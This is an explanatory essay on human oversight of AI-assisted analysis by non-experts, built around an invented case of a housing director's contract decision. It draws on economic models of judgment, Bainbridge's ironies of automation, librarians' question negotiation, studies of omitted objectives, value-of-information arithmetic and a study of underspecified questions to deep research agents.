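# Human oversight of AI-assisted decisions by non-experts, and the judgment of what a decision-maker needs

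## What judgment remains with people when AI does the analysis?

Companies, governments and AI laboratories increasingly give analytical work to AI systems, which gather evidence, calculate, compare options and draft the result. A person then passes on, approves or acts on that result. Human oversight refers to the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system's output and correct, reject or stop it. Most experiments on oversight measure whether people notice wrong output, but few measure whether the work meets a real need. An analysis can be entirely correct and still not help the person who requested it make a decision.

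In an invented case, a city's housing director must decide by Friday whether to renew a contract for street outreach, in which an organisation's workers find people sleeping rough and try to bring them into shelter, treatment or housing. She asks a staff analyst what the evidence shows about street outreach. He types that question into an AI system, which searches the research and returns a review with citations. The studies exist, the figures match them and the summary is fair. The analyst checks several references, finds no mistake and forwards the review, but the director still can't tell from it whether to renew this contract.

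She may have wanted to know how many people this contractor housed last year, what would happen to its clients if the contract lapsed, or whether the city could extend it for three months while it looked for someone better. She may already have believed that outreach works in general, in which case the review was unlikely to change her mind.

The request called for both analysis and judgment of need, but only the analysis was done. Analysis means gathering evidence, calculating, comparing and drafting to answer a question that someone has already set. Judgment of need means deciding which question the analysis must answer, for whom, by when, and which outcomes count as better or worse. The director is the decision-maker, who will choose between the options. The stakeholders are everyone with a legitimate interest in the choice: the director herself, the people sleeping rough, the contractor's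 staff, and the residents who pay for the service. Judgment of need includes taking a view on whose interests the analysis should cover, which the analyst did not do in the request to the AI system.

A human researcher given the same question might well have returned the same review, so the fault does not depend on AI. But AI turns a vague request into a finished document more quickly. An analyst who spends two days reading outreach studies has time to wonder what they are for and to ask the person who requested the review. This explanation is plausible but has not been established.

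### Three ways of not being an expert

For the purposes of oversight, a non-expert is someone who could not do the delegated analysis unaided. Non-experts can lack different kinds of knowledge, and a remedy for one gap may not help with another.

A person overseeing an AI's analysis may lack knowledge of the subject. Someone who has never read research on homelessness will not notice that a study counted people contacted when it should have counted people housed. An overseer may also not know how the AI system searches, what it tends to leave out, how closely it follows the wording of a request, or which of its claims deserve a check. Or they may lack knowledge of the decision-maker's situation, which in the housing case includes the contract terms, the budget, the Friday deadline and the options the director would seriously consider.

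A person can be an expert in the subject, the AI tools or the decision-maker's situation and still be ignorant of the other two. A professor who has spent twenty years on outreach programmes knows the subject better than anyone in city hall but may not know that the contract is up for renewal. The engineer who maintains the city's AI tools knows where they fail but could not say whether the review cites the right studies. The director's deputy knows what worries the director but could not assess the studies or the software. Nobody knows more about her own situation than the director, but she too is a non-expert if she cannot read the research.

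The analyst lacked knowledge of the situation, and training in housing policy or AI would not have prevented his mistake. If he had held a doctorate in housing policy and tested the AI system for months, he would have caught a misquoted study. But he would still have forwarded the review, because he had checked it against the research, which contains nothing about Friday.

### Judgment as the work of finding payoffs

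The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) give a narrower and more exact account of what AI leaves to people in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*. They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap, where prediction means using known information to generate new information. They define judgment as working out how good or bad each outcome would be. Textbook decision theory assumes that the decision-maker already knows this. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume that she has to work it out for each combination of action and circumstance, which takes time or effort.

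Their example is card fraud. A bank approves a transaction it knows is legitimate and refuses one it knows is fraudulent. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it would lose by turning away an honest customer and how much it would lose by paying a thief, and a fraud score, however accurate, includes neither amount.

The formal model has two possible states of the world and two actions. The safe action yields S in either state. The risky action yields either R or r, with R > S > r. The decision-maker does not know which payoff goes with which state, only that the chance of R in any given state is v. Agrawal and colleagues assume that vR + (1 − v)r ≤ S, so a person who knows nothing more takes the safe action.

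If she has no judgment but can perfectly predict which state will occur, the risky action in that state still pays R with probability v and r otherwise. Its expected value is unchanged, so she still takes the safe action, and prediction without judgment has no value in this model.

As an invented example, let R be 100, S 60, r 0 and v one half, with the two states equally likely. The risky action is worth 50 on average, so she takes the 60. A perfect prediction alone would still leave her with 60. If she instead had no prediction but could work out the risky action's payoff in each state without effort, she would take that action only when it was better in both states. This happens a quarter of the time, so she would expect 70. With both effortless judgment and a perfect prediction, she would expect 80.

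Two inputs are complements when more of one raises the value of improving the other, and substitutes when it lowers it. The paper's abstract describes prediction and judgment as complements as long as judgment is not too difficult, but the formal result also requires that judgment not be too easy. In the model, judgment takes time. Each period of thought reveals the payoff in one state with some probability, and later payoffs are worth less. In the numerical example, if delay reduces the value of the 80 by more than a quarter, the decision-maker does better to take 60 at once, and a prediction doesn't help her. If she thinks faster than that, a prediction tells her which state to think about, and each input raises the value of the other. If she thinks so fast that judging one state reduces the payoff's value by less than about 6 per cent, the two become substitutes. Without a prediction,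 she would then judge one state and, if the risky action turned out better there, judge the other too. Better judgment therefore helps her most when she has no prediction, and the gain from adding one shrinks. So in this model, the popular claim that cheap analysis makes human judgment more valuable holds only over a middle range of thinking speeds.

In the same paper, Agrawal and colleagues ask who should do the judging. A machine might give a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being real. Someone must still judge what a biopsy or doing nothing would be worth in each case. They leave open whether a specialist radiologist is the best person for this or whether someone later in the decision process should do it. The distinction between knowing the subject and knowing the situation applies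 in a hospital as it does in a city hall.

Whether better prediction makes human judgment more or less valuable depends on what that judgment finds. In a companion model, in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) suppose that a risky action sometimes carries a hidden opportunity and sometimes a hidden cost, which only a person can spot. Without a prediction, the decision-maker chooses the safe action unless she learns of a hidden opportunity. A good prediction makes her more willing to take the risk, and then only learning of a hidden cost could stop her. Better prediction therefore substitutes for judgment that finds opportunities and complements judgment that finds costs. If AI-written reviews make a city more willing to fund programmes with strong evidence behind them, the most useful colleague is one who has heard, for example, that the contractor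 is about to lose its night staff.

Judging what a decision-maker needs involves more than weighing payoffs, because someone must first see that there is a question worth asking. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) draws a similar distinction between payoff judgment, here defined as the ability to know which action suits a given state, and opportunity judgment, the ability to notice that a piece of work could be started or improved. In its simplest model, a worker spots an improvement in each round with probability γ, gains M from making it, and stops when no further improvement comes to mind. The process is worth γM/(1 − γ). A tool that raises M by one unit therefore adds one unit of value for a worker who spots an improvement half the time, and nine units for a worker who spots one nine times in ten. Opportunity judgment thus always complements the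 tool. Payoff judgment complements it only if the worker does not respond to the tool by cutting effort so much that the work succeeds less often.

The two abilities fit the housing case only loosely. Neither quite covers "for whom" or "by when", and the analyst could have improved his review through many rounds without asking what it was for. Agrawal and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence is thin, because hardly any studies measure these abilities separately. They cite one exception, an experiment by Roldán-Monés (2024) that randomly assigned an AI tool to participants in a university debate competition. Weaker debaters improved in clarity, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues interpret the clarity scores as measuring execution and the others as measuring judgment, but the experiment did not test whether people catch errors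 or whether work meets a need.

A second caution is that judgment may not remain with people. In 2018 the economists called it uniquely human "at the moment", and they had in mind systems that return a forecast or a classification. By 2025 they accepted that generative AI supplies aspects of both kinds of judgment. They had already described one way this might happen. Each time a person overrides a machine because of a hidden cost, the override becomes data, and with enough overrides the machine can infer when such costs arise. They expected this to fail for rare events, for information that people keep private, and where workers who fear replacement sabotage the training. A single contract in a single city looks like a rare event with much of its relevant information unrecorded, though an AI system might still overcome that obstacle.

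### Signing without deciding

The director has other contracts, and the companion model covers this case. Agrawal and colleagues borrow the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which the rules assign, and real authority, which belongs to whoever's input in fact settles the decision. In the model, one person has formal authority over many kinds of decision, which differ in how much a hidden cost or opportunity would matter. The more kinds she monitors, the worse she becomes at judging any one of them.

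Her best policy is to set a cut-off, judging the decisions where hidden factors matter most and following the machine's prediction for the rest. Her input would improve some of the decisions just below the cut-off, even at her current level of skill, but she leaves them to the machine because attending to them would worsen her judgment elsewhere. The machine's share can grow as prediction improves, under conditions the paper specifies. It also grows when decisions with important hidden factors become more common, because she then narrows her attention further to judge those well.

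People in this model hand over decisions they could have improved, and they are right to do so because they have little attention to spare. This result is deduced from assumptions, not drawn from observed behaviour. An important assumption here is that people know beforehand which decisions would benefit from their attention. The analyst did not know this, and he would have judged a request for "the evidence" on a familiar topic to be routine and not worth his attention. The model also assumes that human judgment is accurate whenever people exercise it, which its authors acknowledge is generous.

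A human in the loop is a person who must act, usually by approving, before an AI output takes effect, as the analyst did when he decided to forward the review. Such a person can have formal authority without real authority. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, warn that under pressure or high volume the person can become a rubber stamp, while the AI supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default. They ask whether the person has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the output, which points towards the stricter idea of meaningful human control.

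Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno define AI delegation as adopting an AI-generated recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision with little verification, comparison or deliberation. Asking for background information need not count. The definition is useful because it covers framing, which the analyst adopted unchanged after verifying the facts. How often people delegate in this strong sense is unknown. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that most studies record intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe anyone relying on AI in a decision that matters.

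Overreliance means accepting AI output that one should have rejected or checked. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. If the AI system had recommended renewal, and the director had renewed the contract with a file of the contractor's missed targets in front of her, one could reasonably suspect automation bias.

The actual case is harder to classify. The usual measurements of overreliance would miss it, because they count the wrong answers a person accepts and the analyst accepted none. Yet he did over-rely by the plain definition, since he should not have accepted the review as a reply to the director. General distrust of AI would not have helped him much, because it would have led him to check more citations.

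### Bainbridge's ironies

The economists assume that a decision-maker who lets the machine decide keeps her ability to judge. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had argued against that assumption decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed chemical plants, power stations and flight decks where computers had taken over routine control and a human operator stayed on to watch and step in.

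Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary mix, and often hard, because the easy ones were automated first. Designers may give little thought to helping the operator with them.

The physical skill of controlling a plant fades without use, so an expert operator who has spent years watching a machine do the work may have become a beginner again. An experienced operator brings the plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they build this knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. Operators usually take over after something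 has gone wrong, when they need more skill than average.

Bainbridge distinguished two losses that later writers sometimes conflate. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of use. Failure to form a skill means never acquiring it, because the machine did the work through which people learn it. She noted that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would lack. Whether analysts who delegate to AI suffer either loss is an empirical question, and she could not have had the evidence to answer it.

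Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They remembered the results of their own predictions and decisions, which were more useful to them than raw readings. Someone who steps in suddenly has no such picture. An analyst who receives a finished review is in a similar position. He has the conclusions but hasn't spent hours sorting the studies, so he may not notice, for example, that they all concern large cities while his own is small.

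Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to hopeless, though it looks like the easy job left to people. Laboratory studies had shown that even motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Monitoring is also difficult in principle. If the computer decides because human judgment is not good enough for the task, the human has no sound basis for saying which of its decisions to accept. The operator can only check, at a higher level, whether a decision seems acceptable, and Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

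More than thirty years later, Barry Strauch, a retired accident investigator from the United States transport safety board, found that these problems were still unsolved. His 2017 tribute, which reuses Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, traces her influence on research into automation bias, complacency and loss of skill. It also describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored an automated one. That experiment and the vigilance studies measured whether people notice that something has gone wrong, but did not examine whether the system was pursuing the right goal.

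Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to the housing director's case. Her operators had minutes or seconds to act, whereas the analyst had until Friday, and Bainbridge herself remarked at the end that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her operators also knew their target, such as a temperature or a flight path, and the difficulty was telling whether the machine was keeping to it. The analyst had no such target for judging whether the review was "acceptable". That standard, if there was one, was in the director's head, and the analyst could not have learned it from more practice at reading outreach studies or from a better alarm.

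## How do analysts find out what a decision-maker needs?

If the housing director had a standard in mind for a useful review, the analyst could have asked her what it was. He saw no reason to, because she had already told him she wanted a summary of the evidence on street outreach. But people's requests often differ from their needs, and many people cannot state the need even when asked directly.

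### From a felt need to a request

Librarians dealt with this problem long before AI. Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) drew on taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes in which librarians at specialist libraries described how they find out what a visitor wants. Taylor described four levels through which a need develops. The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction that the person may be unable to put into words. The conscious need is a rambling description of something she is undecided about. The formalized need is a clear statement of her question, and the compromised need is that question recast to suit what she thinks the library's files can deliver.

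The director may have gone through all four. She felt uneasy about the contract. If a colleague had asked why, she might have talked about missed targets, the coming winter and a councillor who kept ringing. Her question, properly stated, was whether this contractor was good enough to keep for another year. But she was writing to a research analyst, whose job is to summarise evidence, so she asked for the evidence. The analyst saw only this last version and passed it to the AI system unchanged.

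Taylor's librarians tried to work back from the compromised request to the need behind it. They asked about the subject, the visitor's purpose, her background and place in the organisation, and the kind of answer she would accept. They also worked out how her request fitted the way the library organised its files. Most of them thought the purpose was critical. Visitors who could not define what they wanted could often explain why they needed it, and the reason sometimes changed the whole search. One request for a directory address became a search on moulds, and a request for a copy of *Aviation Week* became work on a broad company proposal about commercial aviation.

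Librarians learned these purposes by talking with visitors. One librarian complained that people think a question becomes clear once they write it down, but "you get no feedback with writing". In conversation, a librarian can do a brief search, show the visitor the results and ask whether they are what she meant. The visitor learns what the library holds and may change her question. Taylor therefore treated a request as a description of an area of doubt, open to negotiation, rather than a command to fetch something.

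He also described a harder case, in which a vice president sends a capable researcher to the library with a question and the researcher doesn't know what prompted it. The librarian has to make an educated guess from his knowledge of the organisation, or find a tactful way to bring the vice president into the conversation. The housing analyst was in that researcher's position when he typed the director's question into the AI system. If the system had asked him what decision the review was for, he would have had to ask the director.

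Taylor relied on librarians' own accounts and said that no quantitative data on the process existed. He studied need rather than error, but he did not test whether people who negotiated their questions got more useful answers.

In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) gave a reason why a person's first request usually falls short. People look for information because they recognise that what they know is inadequate for some problem, a condition the paper calls an anomalous state of knowledge. They often can't specify exactly what would fix this without the knowledge they lack. Retrieval systems of the time nevertheless looked for the document that most closely matched the request, which assumes that users can specify what they need. Matching also treats a request as the same kind of text as a document, although a person making a request is trying to describe something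 they don't know, rather than setting down what they know as an author does.

Belkin and his co-authors proposed instead asking users to describe their problem in two or three paragraphs. A program would turn each description into a network of associated words, choose a search method to suit the network's structure, and show the user a text with an explanation of why it was chosen. The program would infer from her reaction whether the text suited her problem and whether her need had changed, then search again. In their design study, they concluded that matching documents to a request was intuitively appropriate for only two of 35 users. They got that figure by classifying the users' problems, not by comparing search results, so it doesn't show how much better their own system would have served the other 33.

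Researchers now call a request underspecified when it omits information needed to do the work as the requester intends. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites both of these library-era papers to explain why people give underspecified requests to deep research agents. These AI systems plan searches, read sources and write long reports with citations.

### Managers who ask for everything

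Taylor's visitors tended to ask for something too specific, whereas the operations researcher Russell Ackoff noticed that managers asked for too much. Designers of management computer systems usually decided what information to supply by asking managers what they wanted. Ackoff (1967), in *Management Misinformation Systems*, objected that a manager can know what information she needs only if she knows which decisions she should be making and has an adequate model of each. Few managers meet these conditions. A manager who does not understand what she controls plays safe by asking for everything, and the designer, who understands it even less, tries to supply still more. Ackoff had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages circulating among managers.

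In his example, an oil company wanted to predict sales at future service stations. Its market researchers asked marketing managers which variables mattered and collected almost seventy. They added about half as many again, ran a regression on sales at existing stations, and found about 35 variables statistically significant. A second team built a model that used only traffic flow, and it predicted sales better than the 35 variables together. That team then explained sales by how much time customers thought they would lose by stopping. Most of the market researchers' variables had mattered only because they affected that perception.

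A request for information can be too broad or too narrow because the person has not worked out how the information would bear on the choice. Ackoff's remedy was for an organisation to first identify the important decisions it needs to make, including any that nobody is making. One company he studied decided whether to make or buy each part when the part first entered stock, and had not reconsidered some of those decisions for twenty years. The organisation should then model each decision, because the model shows which information is relevant. Where nobody can build an adequate model, and research would take too long or cost too much, he accepted that someone has to use judgment to guess what is relevant. Renewing one city contract may well be such a decision.

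Even when analysts supply the right material, someone has to evaluate it. One of Taylor's librarians worked for a company whose managers had hoped that chemists and engineers would evaluate for themselves the conflicting measurements the library gathered. The librarian guessed that about 1 per cent did so. Others took the number at the top of the pile, averaged all the numbers or chose the one closest to their own.

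Ackoff's evidence consists mostly of consulting cases, which he presumably chose because they made his point. In one, a company's new stock-control program made the ordinary error of confusing the maximum stock level with the reorder level, and the system was costing almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced. Ackoff found the fault by plotting old stock levels on graph paper. He wrote that the managers could have asked the same simple questions but felt incompetent to do so. The oil company's regression seems to have contained no such mistake, and someone could have checked every coefficient in it without learning that drivers care about lost time.

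### The error of the third kind

Statisticians usually distinguish errors of the first kind, finding an effect that is not there, from errors of the second kind, missing one that is. In 1948 the statistician Frederick Mosteller suggested a third kind, in which someone correctly concludes that several groups are not all alike but picks out the wrong one as the exception. In 1957 another statistician, Allyn Kimball, writing about statistical consultants, used "error of the third kind" to mean giving the right answer to the wrong problem, which is its meaning here.

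Mosteller's error occurs within the analysis, and a better test could reduce it. Kimball's error arises in the communication between consultant and client, so the consultant will not find it by rechecking the arithmetic. The housing review contains the kind of error Kimball described.

Clients can cause this error as easily as consultants. Argyris (1982) described a group of managers who treated their relations at work as a contest. Most of them insisted that a clearer organisational structure and a tighter financial information system would reduce the rivalry. Argyris doubted it, but at their insistence he helped them get the technical advice. A year later, certain errors had disappeared, but the more difficult ones were now camouflaged within the new financial system. The managers who had most strongly resisted working on the rivalry admitted that the system had not reduced it. An analyst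 who had interviewed these managers and recorded their stated needs would have made the same mistake.

### How many objectives people leave out

The housing director may be clearer about her problem than Argyris's managers were and still leave out some of what matters to her. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how many of their own objectives people can list without help. This matters for judging what a decision-maker needs, because someone who forgets an objective will not ask for information about it.

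In the first study, MBA students imagined that they had not yet chosen a business school and wrote down every relevant objective they could think of. They then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and matched the objectives they had written to the ones they had ticked. Any ticked objective without a match was one they recognised as relevant but had not thought of themselves. Finally, they ranked their ten most important objectives.

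The second study repeated this procedure with students on a weekend executive MBA. Students in the first study had ranked their objectives just after seeing which ones they had thought of themselves, and might have favoured those, so the executives ranked theirs about a week later. The third study used a choice that students were facing at the time, which summer internship to take. They had a week to think, received a reminder halfway through, and could consult other people.

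| Study | Decision | People analysed | Objectives ticked as relevant | Listed unaided | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business school, already chosen | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 2 | Executive MBA, already chosen | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 3 | Summer internship, still open | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In all three studies, people had on average missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later ticked, including some important ones. In the first study, 10 per cent had failed to list the objective they ranked first, and 71 per cent had missed at least one of their top five. With the week's delay, these figures were 35 and 79 per cent. In the internship study, students rated the importance of each objective from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to those they had listed and 6.8 to those they had missed.

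The master list may have suggested objectives that participants did not already have. Bond and colleagues argue against this, noting that participants were anonymous and had no reason to tick items just to look thorough. They had also included a bogus objective, about mentoring other employees, in the internship ratings, and students rated it only 2.9. Students therefore did not accept everything on the list, but a plausible objective could still have come to seem important because somebody suggested it. Whether the list reminded people of objectives they already had or suggested new ones, a person's first unaided list is a poor guide to what she will care about once someone has questioned her. The paper offers no direct evidence that missing objectives led to worse decisions, as Bond and colleagues acknowledge.

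In a second paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster for their room. Thinking too narrowly was the reason in about 49 per cent of the 78 usable answers, and thinking too shallowly in about 36 per cent. The researchers then tested several prompts in three experiments. People produced more objectives, of no lower quality, when they were given the names of categories to think about, or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to add more. Giving them sample objectives, or challenging them without the warning, helped less.

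The analyst could use both of the better prompts by asking the director what she wants for the people sleeping rough, the contractor's staff, the budget and next year, and then telling her that she has probably left out something important. An AI system could be given the same prompts to put to her, if it asks clarifying questions at all.

### Elicitation in software and intelligence work

Software developers use the term "requirements engineering" for finding out what people need from a system. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the activity that establishes a system's intended behaviour, its constraints and the conditions for accepting it.

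Suppose a city wants software for recording street outreach visits. An engineer first identifies the stakeholders, including the outreach workers, their clients, the officials who will use the figures and the manager who is paying. She then interviews them, often asking them to describe a recent case rather than list features. Next she writes a specification with requirements concrete enough to test. For example, "easy to use" might become "a worker can record a visit in under a minute without a phone signal". To validate the specification, she shows it or a rough prototype to the stakeholders and asks whether a system that met it would solve their problem. They usually find something wrong, so she revises it, and revises it again when their circumstances change.

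Engineers distinguish validation, which checks whether a specification describes what users need, from verification, which checks whether the finished system meets that specification. A system can pass verification and still be useless if nobody validated its specification. The analyst who checked the review's citations had verified the review. Research on building AI agents also tends to focus more on verification than on validation. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers and found that testing accounted for the largest share of the contributions and requirements accounted for the smallest.

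Ralph Keeney, who co-wrote the studies of objectives, followed a similar sequence in a real company. In 1995 the disc-drive manufacturer Seagate Technology, which had bought about a dozen software firms, wanted to combine them into one business with a common mission. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each. He began with their hopes for the company, then asked about groups they had barely mentioned, such as customers, shareholders and society, and about what they personally wanted from their jobs. He sent each executive a written list to correct, combined the results and presented them to the group.

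Bond and colleagues report that the combined list contained 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named about 14 of them, or 36 per cent, and only one had named more than half. The managers agreed that the full list represented what the company wanted to achieve, though their agreement as a group may hide individual doubts about particular items. Still, the exercise suggests that an analyst who speaks only to the person at the top will miss objectives that that person's colleagues could have supplied.

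Intelligence analysts start from tasking. A customer, such as a minister or a military commander, asks a question, or the agency draws one from the government's standing priorities, and a manager assigns it to an analyst. The analyst should first find out what the customer is deciding, which options she is considering, what she already knows and when the answer will stop being useful. He then identifies what the agency does not know, asks its collectors to look for it, writes an assessment and uses the customer's response to guide the next one.

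In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for intelligence analysis. It lists relevance to the customer separately from accuracy and also requires timeliness. Analysts are expected to explain the implications of their findings, including any opportunities for action. An accurate assessment can therefore still fall short of the standard. To judge relevance, a reviewer must know who the customer is and what she is trying to decide, which he can't learn from the text alone.

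An analyst who works closely with a customer may learn which answer the customer hopes for and supply it. The directive therefore also requires analysts to remain independent of political considerations. Sherman Kent, an early theorist of American intelligence, argued in 1949 that intelligence staff should be close enough to policymakers to receive guidance but not so close that they lose their objectivity.

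A software engineer tries to learn how people actually do the work, what goes wrong, and which requirement each stakeholder would give up if two conflicted. An intelligence analyst tries to learn which options are still open, what the customer already believes, and what would surprise her. People rarely put these things in a written request, often because they seem too obvious or too awkward to mention, but a written brief can record them once somebody has asked. This is what both professions prescribe, and practice may fall well short of it.

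### What information is worth to one decision

Once the analyst knows which decision the director faces, he can estimate whether a piece of research would help her make it. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. It is zero if nothing she could learn would change her choice.

Suppose, with invented figures, that renewing the contract gains the city 0.4 million pounds if the provider is effective and loses 0.6 million if it is not. Not renewing yields zero. The director thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the provider is effective, so the expected value of renewal in millions of pounds is

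0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10.

If p is the chance that the provider is effective, renewal is worth 0.4p − 0.6(1 − p), or p − 0.6, so she should renew if p is above 0.6.

Suppose she could find out for certain whether this provider is effective. She would renew only if it was, so she would expect 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 million pounds. Without the information, she would renew anyway and expect 0.10 million. Perfect information about this provider is therefore worth 0.18 million pounds, and she should not pay more than that for any investigation of it.

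The AI-written review covers outreach programmes in general. Suppose the most favourable review could raise her estimate to 0.75 and the least favourable could lower it to 0.65. Both figures are above 0.6, so she would renew either way, and the review has no value for this decision, however accurate its citations are.

A less impressive piece of work could be worth a good deal. Suppose the analyst spends an afternoon with the contractor's placement records, which have a 0.6 chance of raising the director's estimate to 0.9 and a 0.4 chance of lowering it to 0.4. If the estimate rises, the director renews and expects 0.3 million. If it falls, she declines and gets zero. Her expected result before she sees the records is 0.18 million, which is 0.08 million more than without them, but the records are worth nothing if they arrive after Friday.

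The review's value also depends on who uses it. A director in another city might have the same payoffs but put the chance at 0.62. The same review is equally likely to move her estimate to 0.67 or 0.57. Her expected payoff is 0.02 million pounds without the review and 0.035 million with it, so it is worth 15,000 pounds to her. The analyst can't work out this difference from the review alone, and would have to know each director's current estimate and payoffs, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as the product of judgment.

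### When the purpose is not to choose

This calculation rests on a narrow view of why people want information. *Information Systems in Management Science*, an essay published in *Management Science*, expressed the same view, that information has value to management only because it allows better decisions. But decision-makers also use analysis to justify a choice, learn about a subject and persuade other people. In 1981 Martha Feldman and James March argued that organisations gather far more information than they use in decisions, partly because gathering it signals that they decide responsibly. The director may have already decided on the contract and need a respectable review for the council's file, or she may be new to housing policy and want to understand it. One of Taylor's librarians observed that people who ask about a field next to their own have probably been asked for an opinion,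 and that a general review suits them well.

The calculation can include some of these purposes if the analyst counts more decisions. A review that teaches the director about outreach could improve her choices on other contracts over several years. A review meant to persuade could change the vote of a councillor whose own estimate is close to 0.6, which would make it useful to the councillor's decision. Justification is harder to include. A public body has good reason to show that it considered the evidence, and residents can challenge a decision more effectively when they can see its grounds. But a review commissioned after the choice, to make it look better founded than it was, benefits the director at the expense of the people who rely on the review. Each purpose calls for a different document, which gives the analyst another reason to ask what the review is for.

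The calculation is also correct only if the payoffs include everything that matters. Suppose the director overlooked the fact that ending the contract would disrupt the care of people who trust their outreach workers, a harm she would value at £0.3 million. Declining to renew then yields −£0.3 million instead of zero, so renewal becomes the better choice whenever the chance exceeds 0.3. Including this harm halves the value of perfect information about the provider, from £0.18 million to £0.09 million. The figures also leave open whose losses should count, since the people sleeping rough might value the disruption very differently.

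Finally, the calculation compares only the options that someone has put into it. If the city could extend the contract for three months at a cost of 0.05 million, and learn in that time whether the provider was effective, the director would expect 0.28 − 0.05 = 0.23 million. That is more than twice what she expects from renewing now, but someone would have to mention the extension to her before Friday.

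## Can an AI system work out the need by itself?

An AI system could have mentioned the three-month extension if it had known about the contract, but the analyst's request referred only to street outreach. The system would have had to infer that the request was meant to inform a decision, ask the analyst about it, or find the contract in the city's files. Several experiments from 2026 test how well AI systems infer and ask. Most use simulated users who have a complete written statement of what they want, which the housing director did not have.

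### Deep research agents and incomplete questions

Wen and colleagues began with questions from the work of three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science. The researchers spent two weeks putting these questions to DR Tulu, a deep research agent. When a report did not match what they expected, they rewrote the question and resubmitted it until they were satisfied. This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 pairs, the final question included information missing from the first.

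Of those 176 first questions, 45 per cent lacked scope, such as a period, place or population; 37 per cent lacked a precise technical term; and 33 per cent lacked a preference, such as the criteria for a comparison or the form of the answer. About a fifth lacked more than one of these. The researchers left these details out even though they were asking on their own behalf, with no analyst passing on a decision-maker's request. The logs don't show how often a first question succeeds, because participants shared only conversations in which it had failed.

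To measure the damage, Wen and colleagues took complete questions from three existing benchmarks and had a language model remove the scope, replace technical terms with generic words, remove the preferences, or do all three. Two of the authors checked the results by hand. When they applied the same procedure to the junior researchers' final questions, another model could barely tell the results from the researchers' real first attempts. It picked out the artificial version 58 per cent of the time in one test and 54 per cent in a repeat, where guessing would give 50.

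Three agents then answered the complete and incomplete versions: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another AI model, scored each answer from 0 to 1 against what the complete question required. This score measures how well the answer fits the need, as far as the complete question expresses it. The table gives the average scores on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions.

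| Agent | Complete question | Scope removed | Terms made generic | Everything removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

On the other two benchmarks, removing everything cut scores by 26 to 53 per cent. Removing only preferences lowered scores less, and often the drop was not statistically detectable. This may be partly because the marking criteria came with the benchmarks rather than from a person who held the preferences.

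As a measure of error, Gemini also checked whether the documents each report cited supported the claims attached to them. The share that did hardly changed. With everything removed from the question, it went from 50.5 to 50.9 per cent for DR Tulu and from 70.9 to 68.8 per cent for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. Tongyi DeepResearch gives no explicit citations, so this result covers two agents and two benchmarks. An overseer who checked sources would have found about as many faults in a report on the wrong question as in a report on the right one.

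One benchmark question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the tonsillectomy was left out of the question, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A doctor who had asked about tonsils would notice at once that the answer was about the wrong kind of bleeding, but an assistant who had passed on the shortened question might not.

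Sometimes the agent guessed well. Removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about methotrexate for eczema did not lower the score, because the evidence concerns such patients anyway. An agent can fill a gap correctly when the person wants what most people who use the same words would want.

Wen and colleagues tried to trace each word of the agents' searches to the user's question, earlier searches or documents already retrieved. When the question lacked scope, a larger share of the words came from none of these, presumably because the agents drew on their training. With everything removed, agents also jumped between aspects of the topic more often and narrowed their searches less. They retrieved more new documents but used no more of those documents' terms in later searches. Wen and colleagues suggest that a rising share of untraceable words could warn that a question is incomplete, though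 nobody has yet built such a warning into the agents they tested.

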